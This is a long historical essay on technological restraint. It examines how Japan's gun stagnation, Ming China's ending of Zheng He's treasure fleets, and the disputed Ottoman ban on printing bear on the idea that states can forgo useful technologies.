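Giving up its guns did Japan some harm when Perry came, though less than is usually claimed. No foreign power colonised Japan, and it defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. The consular courts ended in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

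China under the Qing dynasty, which replaced the Ming in 1644, never gave up guns but fared worse than Japan. In *China's Modernization and the End of the Gunpowder Age* and the earlier chapters of his history of gunpowder warfare, Andrade describes a rough parity between China and Europe that lasted into the eighteenth century. He attributes much of the later gap to a long period of relative peace after about 1760, which left Chinese armies out of practice. Britain took Hong Kong in 1842, and British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860.

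Japan fared better than China, although its guns had stagnated for more than two hundred years and China's for about eighty, so the length of the halt alone doesn't explain the outcome. China was the larger market, and Britain attacked it first, so Japan could learn from its defeat. China also suffered a civil war in the 1850s and 1860s that killed millions. Two cases can't separate these causes, but they count against the idea that keeping the gun was enough.

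The Sikh kingdom in the Punjab had strong artillery and infantry drilled by French officers, but Britain still annexed it in 1849. By then Britain's military advantage came from steam engines, machine tools and cheap iron, and Japan would not have gained any of these just by steadily improving its muskets. Better guns at Nagasaki in 1808 might have held off one frigate if they had been manned.

The timing is mixed evidence for the insulation hypothesis. Japan began rearming almost immediately after Perry arrived in 1853, but it had kept its old weapons for 45 years after the Phaeton's visit. During those years, its safety depended less on distance than on other countries' limited interest in attacking it. Japan then rearmed quickly because several of those countries competed to sell it rifles. A state whose rivals refused to sell it weapons would have found rearming much harder.

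Most of the people harmed by the long halt had not chosen the policies behind it. They included a magistrate at Nagasaki and the householders of Kagoshima, and taxpayers under the new government were still paying off the Shimonoseki indemnity in the 1870s. The Tokugawa lost their government. About 8,000 people died in the civil war of 1868 and 1869, fewer than a quarter of the number killed at Shimabara. But hardly anyone in Japan had died in war for more than two centuries before these losses, and most of the people who enjoyed that peace had died by the time the losses began.

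## Ming China and the end of the treasure fleets

Japanese gun design may have stopped without anyone deciding to stop it. In Ming China, officials gave dated orders to end the great ocean-going fleets, so the case is a better test of deliberate restraint. Between 1405 and 1433 the court sent seven expeditions into the Indian Ocean under Zheng He, a eunuch in the emperor's service. In the mid-1430s it dismissed crews, broke up ships and forbade the building of new deep-sea vessels. Diamond, who discusses both cases, thinks Japan could drop the gun because it was isolated, and China could drop its fleets because a single government ruled the whole country.

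### The seven voyages

Zheng He came from a Muslim family in Yunnan, in the far south-west. Ming troops invading the region captured him as a boy, and he became a eunuch servant to one of the emperor's sons. The prince overthrew his nephew in 1402 and took the throne as the Yongle emperor. He started ordering ships in 1403. *The Zheng He Voyages* (Wade 2004) lists orders that year for 137 ocean-going ships from Fujian and almost 400 from other commands, followed by 1,180 more in 1405 and 48 "treasure ships", the largest class, in 1408.

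The first fleet carried about 27,800 men. Historians disagree about the number of ships. Zhang Jian's study of a novel about the voyages, *羅懋登《西洋記》所誇大之鄭和下西洋規模研究* (2014), puts the maximum for any one voyage at 208. Others go as high as 317, a figure that probably comes from adding 62 treasure ships to a total of 255 that already includes them. According to *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans* (2014), an article for teachers, the treasure ships sailed with supply ships, water tankers, warships with cannon and oared patrol boats.

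The fleets followed centuries-old merchant routes. They left in winter on the north-east monsoon and returned in summer on the south-west monsoon, so a round trip took about a year and a half, as the Fudan University historian Zou Zhenhuan explains in Sixth Tone's *The Forgotten Legacy of China's Greatest Explorer* (2026). The first three voyages went via Java, Sumatra and Sri Lanka to Calicut in south-west India. The fourth reached Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, and later ones went on to Arabia and East Africa.

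The official Ming history, which scholars of the next dynasty compiled, offers two motives for the voyages. Yongle suspected that his deposed nephew had escaped overseas, and he wanted "to display his soldiers in strange lands". Li Jinming (2005), in *鄭和下西洋與中國海洋文化的發展*, finds neither convincing and stresses the tribute trade, in which foreign rulers sent envoys and goods to acknowledge the emperor's supremacy and received more valuable gifts in return. Yongle had seized his throne by force, so visits from foreign envoys were especially useful to him.

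Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of the treasure fleets. In a sixteenth-century story, the voyages cost several hundred thousand in money and grain, and tens of thousands of people died. In *盜走燒燬鄭和下西洋檔案的罪人*, a study of what happened to the fleet's records, Shi Cunlong (2010) thinks that a copyist got one character wrong and that the cost should read tens of millions.

The fleets also brought back valuable goods. In 1436 officials sent three million catties (nearly 1,800 tonnes) of pepper and sappanwood, a red dyewood, from the stores at Nanjing to Beijing. Siu (2023), in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings*, estimates that the court resold pepper at a gross profit of 700 to 1,900 per cent and argues that the voyages made money. But gross profit on pepper excludes spending on ships, gifts and the pay of 27,000 men, so it can't show whether an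 expedition covered its costs.

### How large the treasure ships were

According to the official history, the largest ships were 44 zhang long and 18 wide (447 by 183 feet, or about 136 by 56 metres). For comparison, the gun deck of Nelson's flagship Victory was 186 feet long. Edward Dreyer, a historian of the Ming, accepted very large dimensions in his 2006 book on Zheng He. According to *China at sea*, Mirsky's review of the book, Dreyer wrote that more than sixty ships in each fleet were 385 to 440 feet long and resembled huge, shallow river barges.

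Church's *An Investigation into the Plausibility of 450-ft Treasure Ships*, first published in 2005, concentrates on sources from before 1597, because some scholars think the ships' official dimensions come from a novel of that year by Luo Maodeng. Zhang shows that Luo exaggerated, turning 27,000 men into more than 100,000 and voyages of one to two years into one of more than seven. Luo also gave the fleet over a thousand ships and enlarged its anchors from nine Chinese feet to more than eighty.

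However, the novel may not be the original source. Witt (2015) notes in *Sanbao taijian Xiyang ji tongsu yanyi*, an annotated bibliography, that Church also traces the huge dimensions to the *Yingya shenglan*, an account by Ma Huan, an interpreter who sailed with the fleet. The dimensions are first-hand evidence if Ma Huan recorded them himself, but a later copyist may have added them.

The physical evidence for the ships' size is just as hard to interpret. Excavators at the Nanjing shipyard found a rudderpost 11 metres long, but the ship length estimated from it depends on the type of ship assumed, because a flat-bottomed vessel needs a deep rudder to keep it from drifting sideways. Hull strength is also a problem. The American schooner Wyoming, launched in 1909 with a deck about 330 feet long, flexed so much in heavy seas that her crew had to keep pumping, despite metal bracing in her hull.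 A wooden ship a third longer would have flexed even more.

Sixth Tone puts the largest ships at 70 metres, about half the official length. According to Witt, Church links the defence of the larger figure, "despite contrary evidence", to national pride. Her doubts about that figure are persuasive but matter little to the question of restraint, because at 70 metres the ships would still have been among the largest afloat, and no other state was sending fleets of that size across the Indian Ocean.

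### Diplomacy or armed coercion

Joseph Needham, the British historian of Chinese science, contrasted the friendly visits of the Ming fleets with the Portuguese, who came to the same waters in 1498 and waged war there. The historian Robert Finlay called this picture "seriously skewed", according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Ming Voyages*. Dreyer's *Zheng He* also rejects it, concluding that the voyages' purpose was "power projection", meant to make the states of the region acknowledge Ming power (quoted in Armstrong's 2007 review of the book).

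Wade goes furthest, describing the voyages as an early form of maritime colonialism that sought control of ports and sea lanes instead of land. In 1407 the fleet killed 5,000 people at Palembang in Sumatra, where it captured Chen Zuyi, described as a pirate in Chinese records. Local forces in Java killed 170 of Zheng He's men the same year. Yongle demanded 60,000 liang (more than two tonnes) of gold in compensation and reminded the Javanese king that a Ming army had just invaded Annam (northern Vietnam). In 1411 Zheng He stormed the Sri Lankan capital and took the king to Nanjing, and the emperor appointed a replacement. In 1415 he captured a faction leader in a civil war in northern Sumatra. The fleet also had garrisoned depots on Sumatra and at Malacca, which controlled the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea.

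Some of Wade's other evidence is weaker. He writes that perhaps 26,000 of the 28,000 men on some voyages were military, but the list he relies on gives a total of 26,800 for ordinary soldiers, sailors and clerks. He also uses Luo's novel as evidence of massacres, although he grants only that it "seems to have some basis" in the events. He infers coercion from the number of rulers who travelled to China, since Southeast Asian kings seldom left home. But Malacca's ruler, at least, had a good reason to go, because Ming support, as Wade himself says, let the new port ignore threats from Java and Siam.

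Chinese scholars mostly draw a different conclusion from the same battles. Sun Jinghao (孙竞昊, 2020), in a survey of the dispute, accepts that the fleets used force but says they did so to maintain peaceful relations, which made them essentially different from European colonisers. Zou calls their use of force extremely restrained and points out that they founded no colonies. The question is politically sensitive. *Mainland China's Global Historiography in Search of Grand Narratives* (Hompot, 2023) describes how the Chinese state has used Zheng He in its cultural diplomacy, particularly since it launched the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, in 2013.

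Dreyer's reading fits the evidence best. The fleets fought only a few battles in almost thirty years, but with thousands of soldiers aboard they seldom needed to. By ending the voyages, China therefore gave up a useful way to influence weaker states across the sea, but one that did little to protect China from invasion.

### How the voyages ended

The voyages stopped and started several times. In 1421 lightning burned down three halls of the new palace in Beijing, completed only four months earlier. Yongle took the fire as a warning from Heaven and invited criticism. Many officials attacked the voyages. Siu thinks this was safer than attacking Yongle's policies as a whole. The emperor was furious but suspended the voyages and the building of sea-going ships. He also imprisoned some critics, and later the finance minister, Xia Yuanji, who opposed both the voyages and another campaign against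 the Mongols.

Early in 1424 Yongle ordered Zheng He to sail again, but the emperor died that summer. His son, the Hongxi emperor, had relied on the civil officials to win the succession, and in his first decree he promised to end the voyages. He died within a year. The next emperor, Xuande, took after his grandfather. In 1430, soon after Xia's death, he ordered a seventh voyage, which left early in 1431 and returned in 1433.

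The Xuande emperor died in 1435, and senior officials governed for his eight-year-old successor, the Zhengtong emperor. According to Siu, they abolished the post of commander of sea-going ships, dismissed its troops, and had ships broken up or rebuilt as "fast boats" that could not cross open sea. The surviving order covers only the province of Zhejiang, so the scale of the destruction is uncertain. The officials moved marines to transport work on the rivers, cancelled most official manufacture of silk, porcelain and ironware, and sent foreign envoys home by way of Malacca, where they had to change ships. Mirsky notes that the court banned the construction of deep-sea vessels in 1436.

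This was not quite final, because as the young emperor gained influence he gave envoys from Bengal a new sea-going ship, against the trend of the previous few years. In the 1440s he also sent missions to Sumatra and to Champa, in what is now southern Vietnam. In 1446 he planned to punish a high official for delivering a ship late to envoys from the Ryukyu kingdom. In 1449 he led an army against the Mongols, who destroyed it at Tumu, north-west of Beijing, and captured him. His officials put his brother on the throne and tightened the limits on maritime trade again.

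### Why the court gave up the fleets

The treasure fleets were one of Yongle's cheaper projects, although expense is the traditional explanation for their end and complaints from the time support it. He also built a new capital, rebuilt the Grand Canal, led five campaigns against the Mongols and occupied Vietnam. The official account gives 800,000 troops for the Vietnam invasion, and even the lower modern estimate that Wade cites, 215,000, is about eight times the size of Zheng He's crews. Siu says the voyages took only a small share of the government's budget. Shortage of money explains why officials wanted cuts, but not why they were so determined to prevent the voyages from resuming.

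Siu attributes the end of the voyages to a struggle over who controlled the money. The Ming emperor and the civil government drew on the same treasuries, to which eunuchs held the keys and for which officials kept the accounts. Yongle gave the eunuch commanders special edicts that let them take money and goods for the voyages, and the pepper and other imports they brought back went into stores under eunuch control. The officials therefore had to pay for the voyages but could not spend the proceeds. To cover the costs, they printed paper money, imposed extra levies and bought goods on credit. Siu thinks the officials' greatest fear was that future emperors could use the same method to pay for anything they liked.

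The officials' actions in 1435 and 1436 support this view. They audited the eunuchs' offices, took over the stores of foreign goods and assigned the emperor a fixed income in silver, converted from 15 per cent of the tax grain. These measures would be hard to explain if the officials had objected only to the price of ships. The fear of a precedent is largely Siu's inference, since the complaint he quotes from 1421 is that the tribute missions drained the country. But the rivalry explains the timing well, because the voyages went ahead when an emperor was strong and stopped when he depended on his officials.

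The move to Beijing probably helped the opponents of the voyages without being decisive. Yongle made the city his capital in 1421, and the last great voyage sailed ten years later. The reopened Grand Canal had a more direct effect on shipping. The historian Jung-pang Lo showed that by the Song dynasty (960–1279) six coastal provinces held over half the population and supplied most of the state's revenue. A government in the north had to bring in grain from the south, and sending it by sea had kept large ships in use and provided work for shipyards and sailors, which the treasure fleets also needed. Once barges could carry the grain inland, the grain ships were no longer needed, and in 1435 the court stopped using the sea route altogether.

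The Mongol frontier is the weakest explanation for the decision to end the voyages in the 1430s. The Yongle emperor fought the Mongols and sent out fleets in the same years, and the defeat at Tumu in 1449 came thirteen years after the ban on building deep-sea ships. The frontier better explains why nobody revived the fleets. After Tumu, anyone who proposed a voyage to Calicut had to justify not spending the money on the northern border.

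Dreyer adds that the expeditions were never a navy in the ordinary sense. As Mirsky reports his argument, no government department was responsible for them, and they were an exception to the state's long concern with its land borders. Most armies and fleets survive budget cuts partly because their officers and ministers defend them. Zheng He's fleets depended instead on the emperor and his eunuchs, so officials could dismantle them once a child was on the throne.

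The Ming government ended an expensive programme while the underlying technology remained in use, as the United States later did with its nuclear-powered aircraft. Nobody involved argued that large ships were too dangerous to exist. The case counts as technological restraint under the broad definition, but it offers little evidence about whether a state can hold back a technology because it fears the consequences.

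### Liu Daxia and the missing records

In a popular story, Liu Daxia, an official in the Ministry of War, hid the old sailing routes so that nobody could revive the voyages. A eunuch had recommended new voyages to the Chenghua emperor in the 1470s, and the emperor had asked the ministry for the routes, but Liu reached the file first. The minister had a clerk beaten and kept him searching for three days. Afterwards Liu said that the voyages had wasted money and lives, and that the records should be destroyed even if they still existed. The minister bowed to him and predicted, correctly, that Liu would one day have his job.

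The earliest version of the story that Shi found was written by Zhang Tie around 1530, more than fifty years after the supposed event. In this version Liu only hides the file. Yan Congjian repeated the story almost unchanged in about 1574. The burning first appears around 1617 in a book by Gu Qiyuan, who calls it an old tradition.

The court records of Chenghua's reign don't mention the incident, and neither do the epitaphs of Liu and his minister. Liu's official biography instead credits him with hiding files about Yongle's invasion of Annam when Wang Zhi, a powerful eunuch, wanted to start another war there. Yan noticed how similar the two stories were but left the question for others to investigate. Shi concludes that the tale about Zheng He probably grew out of the one about Annam.

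Some of Shi's arguments are stronger than others. He says that the records of seven voyages would have been too bulky to hide, but in the story the emperor asks only for the sailing routes, which could have been one file. He also points out that a chart of the route survives in a military handbook of 1628, though its compiler may have used a copy made before the 1470s. More important, Shi quotes an early draft of the official history, which reports that in 1475 the emperor asked for the routes because he intended to send ships, and that the ministry shelved the matter. So the emperor probably made a request, and someone in the ministry probably obstructed it. There is no good evidence of a fire. Siu accepts that officials had the archive destroyed, but he cites Yan, in whose version Liu only hides the file and says that it deserved to be destroyed.

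Even if Liu burned every page, he did so forty years after the fleets had gone. People could still read the accounts of Ma Huan and other crew members. A later emperor lacked ships, trained crews and officials willing to pay for them. Shi thinks most of the papers disappeared during the fall of the Ming and the wars that followed.

### The sea ban

The sea ban, which restricted private overseas trade and travel, was older than the treasure fleets, though many short accounts treat the end of the fleets as the moment when China closed itself to the sea. The first Ming emperor introduced the ban in 1371, while remnants of his defeated rivals were joining forces with pirates offshore. In the phrase Li quotes, not a plank was to go to sea. Foreign trade was then legal only through tribute missions, so the ban and the tribute system worked together.

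Yongle enforced the ban while he sent out his fleets, and Siu thinks he did so partly to protect the court's monopoly. In 1431, with the seventh voyage under way, Xuande refused a request from Zhejiang to let coastal people fish. In 1437, after the voyages had ended, the court granted a similar request from the region around Nanjing. The ban loosened just as the voyages stopped. Smugglers used fishing boats as cover, and many of those the government caught in the following decades were local officials or military officers.

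The new freedom also caused trouble. In 1449 the rebel Huang Xiaoyang attacked the southern coast with more than 300 ships and besieged Guangzhou for months. The court renewed the ban that year and again in 1459 and 1460, but provincial officials kept making exceptions. Coastal shipping became legal in Fujian after 1452 and in Zhejiang after 1472. In 1488 Ch'oe Pu, a shipwrecked Korean, saw merchants in the south-east openly selling foreign goods. Between the 1490s and 1510s, officials in Guangdong obtained permission for foreign merchants to trade there.

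Siu's claim that private trade grew because the state fleets had left a gap is plausible, but his evidence consists largely of prosecutions, which may have risen because of stricter policing as well as more smuggling. Yang Guozhen (2002), in *東亞海域漳州時代的發端*, describes how merchants from the bay around present-day Xiamen built a trading network by exploiting gaps in the law, dealing with the Portuguese at an island called Wuyu. Yang thinks the court's celebrated victory over smugglers at Zoumaxi in the late 1540s was a myth spread by supporters of the ban. By his account, the government had in fact destroyed a growing maritime economy.

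Piracy and smuggling then became much worse, and in the 1550s raiders, many of them Chinese, plundered the coast. In 1567 the court allowed private merchants to trade overseas. It had restricted them for almost two centuries, but they had never stopped building ships.

The Ming also kept adopting foreign weapons while the ban was in force. Their coastal forces fought Portuguese ships near Guangzhou in 1521 and 1522, drove them off both times and captured some of their guns. These were breech-loaders, which a crew could fire quickly by swapping in preloaded chambers. Within a few years government workshops were copying them. Chinese shipbuilders also imitated a Portuguese oared vessel to carry the new guns and called their version a centipede ship, after its rows of oars. A mid-sixteenth-century treatise on a Nanjing shipyard describes the original as having forty oars on each side.

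### Columbus and the rival courts

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Diamond contrasts the Ming court with the several rulers Columbus could ask for support. Columbus, an Italian, served the duke of Anjou and then asked the king of Portugal for ships. When the king refused, he tried two Spanish noblemen and finally Ferdinand and Isabella, who turned him down and then changed their minds. Diamond argues that if any of the first rulers had controlled all of Europe, the voyage might never have taken place. In China, a quarrel between two factions at one court stopped the fleets everywhere, and without shipyards nobody could start them again.

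But Columbus was asking for much less. He crossed the Atlantic with three ships and 90 men, according to a lecture that UCLA reported, while one of Zheng He's fleets carried about 28,000. Later European expeditions were also small, with four ships and about 160 men under da Gama and five ships and 265 men under Magellan.

A rich merchant in Fujian could have paid for three ships, and many such merchants illegally sent ships abroad. They sailed to Southeast Asia and Japan, where they could make money. They already had the sea route to Asian goods that Columbus and da Gama wanted, so they had little reason to look for a way round Africa or across the Pacific, even if they could have asked several courts for support.

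The Ming decision was also less final than Diamond implies. Emperors or their officials suspended the voyages in 1421, resumed them in 1424, stopped them again within months and sent out one more fleet in 1431. Political unity made the voyages easy to stop, but it also allowed a single determined emperor to restart them, as Xuande did after six years. In the 1430s China lost the yards and crews for one very large kind of expedition, but it could still build seagoing ships.

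Diamond's argument works better for expeditions of that size. Only the emperor could pay for 27,000 men, and when he stopped in the 1430s, he had no rival at sea and no second Chinese ruler competing with him for tribute and prestige. When the Portuguese began to profit from the sea, Spain had to respond or lose the trade. Columbus could ask several rulers for support, but it mattered more that each ruler had to worry about what the others would do if he refused.

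The case fits the insulation hypothesis fairly well, at least at the time the fleets ended, because in 1436 no state could use their absence against China. The Ming court never gave up its armies on the northern frontier, where it had dangerous neighbours.

### What rivals did to China, and when

Da Gama reached India 65 years after Zheng He's last fleet came home. Dreyer argues that if China had kept up its armadas, the Portuguese "would have found a powerful navy in control of the Indian Ocean". This is possible, but it depends on the Ming paying for huge fleets through two generations without an opponent at sea, and on the expeditions, which went home after each voyage, becoming a permanent force. Wade finds signs that the Ming were still trying to police trade in Southeast Asia in 1445, when they captured three Javanese who had sailed to Siam, but this is weak evidence that they controlled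 the sea.

Malacca, an ally that had grown up under Ming protection, was the first to suffer from the absence of the fleets. The Portuguese captured it in 1511, and the Ming court told them to give it back but sent no ships. A fleet like Zheng He's could probably have made the attack much riskier. China mainly lost influence in a region that no longer mattered much to the court.

China did well against foreign powers on its own coast for a long time. It beat the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522, and later let them live at Macau on Chinese terms. When Hideyoshi's armies invaded Korea in the 1590s, intending to go on to China, the Ming sent soldiers and warships, and in 1598 a Chinese and Korean fleet badly damaged the Japanese as they withdrew. The worst raids from the sea, in the 1550s, owed more to the ban on private trade than to the loss of ships built to awe foreign kings.

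The dynasty fell in 1644 to Chinese rebels and then to the Manchus, who came overland from the north-east. No foreign navy inflicted a major defeat on China until Britain did in the Opium War, four centuries after the last voyage. Even if the Ming and their successors had kept building treasure ships to the old design, those ships could not have stopped British steamers. To hold the coast in 1840, China would have needed to keep improving its navy for all four centuries, and for most of that time it had no enemy at sea strong enough to force it to.

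## The Ottoman Empire and the printing press

Ming China could drop its treasure fleets because no rival at sea could exploit their absence. The Ottoman Empire, by contrast, had strong enemies on its borders for centuries, including the Habsburgs, Venice, Iran and Russia. Yet Ottoman Muslims had no press of their own until the 1720s, nearly three hundred years after Gutenberg. If the sultans chose this delay, it is a serious counterexample to the insulation hypothesis, because an exposed state held back one of the most useful inventions of the age for about as long as the Tokugawa ruled Japan.

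In the standard account, the Ottomans chose to restrict printing. Sultan Bayezid II forbade printing in Arabic script in 1485, on pain of death, and his son Selim I renewed the decree in 1515. The ban shut Muslims out of printing because they wrote Turkish, the language of government, in Arabic letters. Ahmed III lifted it in 1727, when he let İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, open a press in Istanbul with a partner, Mehmed Said Efendi. Reference works still present the first decree as fact, though not always with the same date, and History of Information's *Sultan Bayezid II Prohibits Turks from Printing* gives 1484.

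### The missing decrees

Nobody has produced the text of either decree. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz traced the citations for the ban back to a single French book. According to Blair (2023), who taught her, Schwartz found evidence of only two sultans' decrees about printing. One protected merchants who imported printed books, and the other was Müteferrika's permit.

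The French book, published in 1584, is by André Thevet, a priest who had travelled in the empire in 1549 but knew no Arabic. The man who had written Thevet's book on the Americas sued him for taking the credit. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) quotes Thevet's passage about the sultans, which differs from the modern story. Thevet dates Bayezid's order to 1483 and says that it forbade Turks to use printed books, but he does not mention a ban on printing them. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) dates the earliest known book in Arabic type to 1514, in Italy, so an order in 1483 would have kept Turks away from books in alphabets that few of them could read.

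İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* calls the claims of a ban unfounded. No text of a ban survives, but *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) points out that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so a real decree could have been lost. The best witness against a ban is Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who knew Turkish, lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war in the late seventeenth century and later founded a press in Bologna. He wrote that people were wrong in their common belief that the Turks were forbidden to print. This is good evidence for his own time, but a sultan's orders lapsed when he died, so Marsigli's account doesn't show what Bayezid did two centuries earlier.

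### Presses in other alphabets

Jews expelled from Spain opened the first press in the Ottoman Empire, in Istanbul, in 1493. Armenians followed in 1567 and Greeks in 1627. Sabev knows of no permit for any of them. When the authorities intervened, it was often because of quarrels among Christians. In January 1628 janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, destroyed the Greek press after Jesuits with French support persuaded the court that the press was hostile to Islam. In 1701 officials closed an Armenian press that printed Catholic books, but left other Armenian printers alone because they had been printing for so long.

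Muslims could also buy imported books. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two Italian merchants, the Bandini brothers, who sold printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. People had been breaking open their shipments and taking the goods for little or no payment. The Medici press in Rome added the order to its Arabic edition of Euclid, presumably to reassure buyers (Leber 2025, *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*).

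There is better evidence for a narrower restriction, on non-Muslims printing in Arabic type. Pierre Belon, a French naturalist who was in Istanbul in the 1540s, and Nicolas de Nicolay, another French traveller, both reported that Jewish printers there could not use it. In 1634 a Jewish book collector who hoped to print there in Hebrew, Arabic and Latin wrote that he would have to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters because the Turks did not want Arabic type. These reports agree, and the collector had a practical reason to know. They suggest a rule, or at least a firm understanding, that non-Muslims should not print in the script of the Qur'an.

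They do not show that a Muslim who asked for a press would have been refused. The restriction had loosened even for Christians by 1706, when the Metropolitan of Aleppo began printing church books in Arabic type. Pearse thinks the missing decrees are a technical detail, since there was plainly a ban in practice. But his main evidence is that Muslims did not print, which would also be true if none had tried.

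### Müteferrika's press

Müteferrika submitted a treatise on the benefits of printing and asked to print dictionaries and books on subjects such as history, medicine, astronomy and geography. He left out the Qur'an, theology and religious law, and Sabev suspects he did so to avoid objections. The chief mufti, the empire's highest religious authority, approved on condition that educated people checked the proofs, and the sultan appointed three judges and a Sufi sheikh to oversee the work.

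In his edict, the sultan promises that the Western technique will be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again. Coşgel and colleagues take this as a sign that he was lifting a severe restriction. However, the sultan attributes the shortage of books to the Mongol invasions, the loss of Muslim Spain, fires and careless copying, and does not mention an earlier prohibition. Müteferrika wrote that Ottoman statesmen had often considered a press but had nobody who knew the craft. This is hard to believe, because Jews had been printing in Istanbul for more than two centuries, though it may have been true of the city's Muslims.

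Müteferrika printed sixteen titles between 1729 and his death, usually 500 copies at a time. Sabev estimates a total of about 9,700 copies, of which 2,976 were listed as unsold in a 1747 inventory of Müteferrika's estate. Selling two-thirds in seventeen years was respectable, since many early European printers went bankrupt after a title or two. But the books were expensive. They sold at first for about 11 piasters on average, while the manuscripts in his estate were worth about 3 each. His two-volume dictionary cost as much as a horse. The printed books cost more partly because they were longer, and manuscript copies of the same long works cost even more.

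The press worked only intermittently after he died, and Coşgel and colleagues count 33 titles for the whole century. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire to the nineteenth century. Muslims still printed very little for several decades after the supposed ban ended, which suggests that something other than a decree had been holding them back.

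### Scribes and sultans

European visitors often blamed the scribes for the delay in adopting the press. Marsigli put their number in Istanbul at 90,000, surely a wild exaggeration, and said the Turks did not want to deprive them of a living. The Austrian baron Joseph von Petrasch reported in 1747 that scribes and scholars had blocked a plan for a press in the second half of the seventeenth century. Sabev thinks the scribes were probably far more responsible than the clergy.

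Ottoman scribes could hardly have held off the press for more than two centuries unless the state had its own reasons to side with them. The scribes of Paris also fought the press, and they delayed it by only twenty years. Many people from the Ottoman manuscript trade also adapted easily once presses opened. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that senior judges restarted Müteferrika's press after his death and that religious scholars and calligraphers were indispensable to the state press of the early nineteenth century. *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East* (Blair and Zeghal, 2025) reports a similar finding for Cairo, where printing grew out of the copying trade. Most of this evidence comes from a century or more after the delay, when attitudes may have changed.

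Coşgel and colleagues look for the state's reasons in taxation. Religious scholars taught people to accept the sultan's right to rule, which made taxes easier to collect, and their authority came from teaching texts in person. Printed books would have let people learn without them. In the model, θ measures how productively society uses the press, from 1 (no press) to a maximum of θ*. The economy then produces a surplus of S₀θ, and the ruler collects the share β₀e^(γθ). The number γ is negative if printing weakens the scholars who support him. His revenue is

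R = β₀S₀θe^(γθ),

which grows with θ as long as 1 + γθ is positive. The ruler therefore leaves the press free if γ is above −1/θ*. If γ is below −1, he suppresses it. In between, he allows it up to the point θ = −1/γ.

Suppose that free printing would double the surplus, so that θ* = 2, and set the ruler's revenue without a press at 100.

| γ | Revenue with a free press | Ruler's best policy | Revenue under that policy |
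|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 148 | leave it free | 148 |
| −0.8 | 90 | allow it up to θ = 1.25 | 102 |
| −1.2 | 60 | suppress it | 100 |

On this account, the earlier sultans fit the bottom row and Ahmed III fits the middle one. Between their reigns, the clergy had lost public respect as a few families took over the top posts. Five families supplied 12 of the 42 chief muftis of the seventeenth century. Provincial notables had meanwhile become another source of support for the sultans. European rulers already depended less on the Church before Gutenberg, so they had less to lose from printing.

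The model shows how a ruler could rationally refuse an invention that would make his subjects richer. But nobody can measure γ, and Coşgel and colleagues choose its value to fit the history. The order of 1588 is also hard to reconcile with their explanation, because a sultan who feared that people would learn from printed Arabic books had little reason to protect merchants selling them, unless he thought the trade too small to matter.

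### Readers and costs

Low demand may explain more. The Medici press printed Arabic works by Muslim scholars in the 1590s, partly for export. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence still listed 810 copies of Avicenna's medical *Canon*, 1,967 of a commentary on Euclid and 1,129 of a work on geography. In Istanbul in the 1670s, the French scholar Antoine Galland saw a bookseller try for a long time to sell the printed Avicenna without success, although it was much cheaper than a manuscript. Readers had some reason to distrust such books, because European printers made many mistakes in Arabic.

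The empire also had few readers. Historians usually put its literacy rate at 2 to 3 per cent even around 1800, compared with 10 to 30 per cent in sixteenth-century western Europe, though Coşgel and colleagues warn that nobody has studied Ottoman literacy systematically. Sabev examined the estates of Istanbul's ruling class from 1724 to 1747 and found only 335 people who owned more than three books.

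But these readers mostly owned religious books, which the 1727 permit barred Müteferrika from printing. When the calligrapher Osman Zeki Bey printed 6,000 copies of the Qur'an in the 1870s and 1880s, he and his sons made a fortune. The permit therefore explains some of the low demand.

Printing in Arabic was also expensive to start. The letters join and change shape with their position in a word, so a printer needs many more kinds of type than for the Latin alphabet. Catholic missionaries took a press and 349 pieces of Arabic type to Isfahan in Iran around 1628, but seem never to have printed an Arabic-script book there. A printer also has to buy the paper for a whole edition before selling a copy, while a scribe can wait for an order. Müteferrika and his partner borrowed from the treasury to print their dictionary, and his equipment and unsold books made up about 80 per cent of his estate.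 These costs could deter a private investor, but the Ottoman government paid for cannon and could have afforded a press.

A mixture of these causes fits the evidence best. Religious sensitivity kept non-Muslims from using Arabic type, scribes met most of the demand for books, and few Muslims had both the skill and the money to try printing. Only the limit on non-Muslim printers looks like a government decision, so only that limit counts as technological restraint.

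### What the delay cost

*Ottoman Governance and Development*, a summary published by Broadstreet and written by the researchers who did the study, reports that European counties under Ottoman rule for longer had fewer printshops and universities in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and have lower incomes today. The study also compares literacy on either side of the old Ottoman–Habsburg border in Romania, assuming that places just across the border from each other were otherwise alike. Illiteracy was about 20 percentage points higher on the Ottoman side around 1864, 11 points higher in 1880 and 7.5 points higher in 1948. The gap had almost closed by 2002.

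The researchers attribute much of this to late printing. The border comparison can show that the two empires left different levels of literacy, but it can't separate the effect of the press from that of schools, taxes or other differences between them. Romania is also a poor test of the effect of late printing in Arabic script, because its people did not read Turkish and, by Sabev's account, printers in Wallachia, on the Ottoman side, had been producing church books since the early sixteenth century.

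### How a delay became a ban

Schwartz also asked why one sentence by an unreliable traveller lasted so long. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she argues that early modern Europeans used the ban to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy. Blair adds that nineteenth-century Ottoman and Arab reformers found the story of religious opposition useful because it supported their case for limiting the influence of religion. The story of Japan's lost guns spread in a similar way, because both sides of the American gun debate could use it.

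In both Japan and the Ottoman Empire, later writers thought the technology so obviously useful that only a prohibition could explain its absence. Schwartz objects even to asking why the Ottomans adopted printing late, because the question treats Europe's path as the normal one. This objection goes too far, since some Ottomans noticed the lack of printing themselves. In the mid-seventeenth century, the scholar Kātib Çelebi complained that without printing it was difficult to reproduce even a single page of a map.

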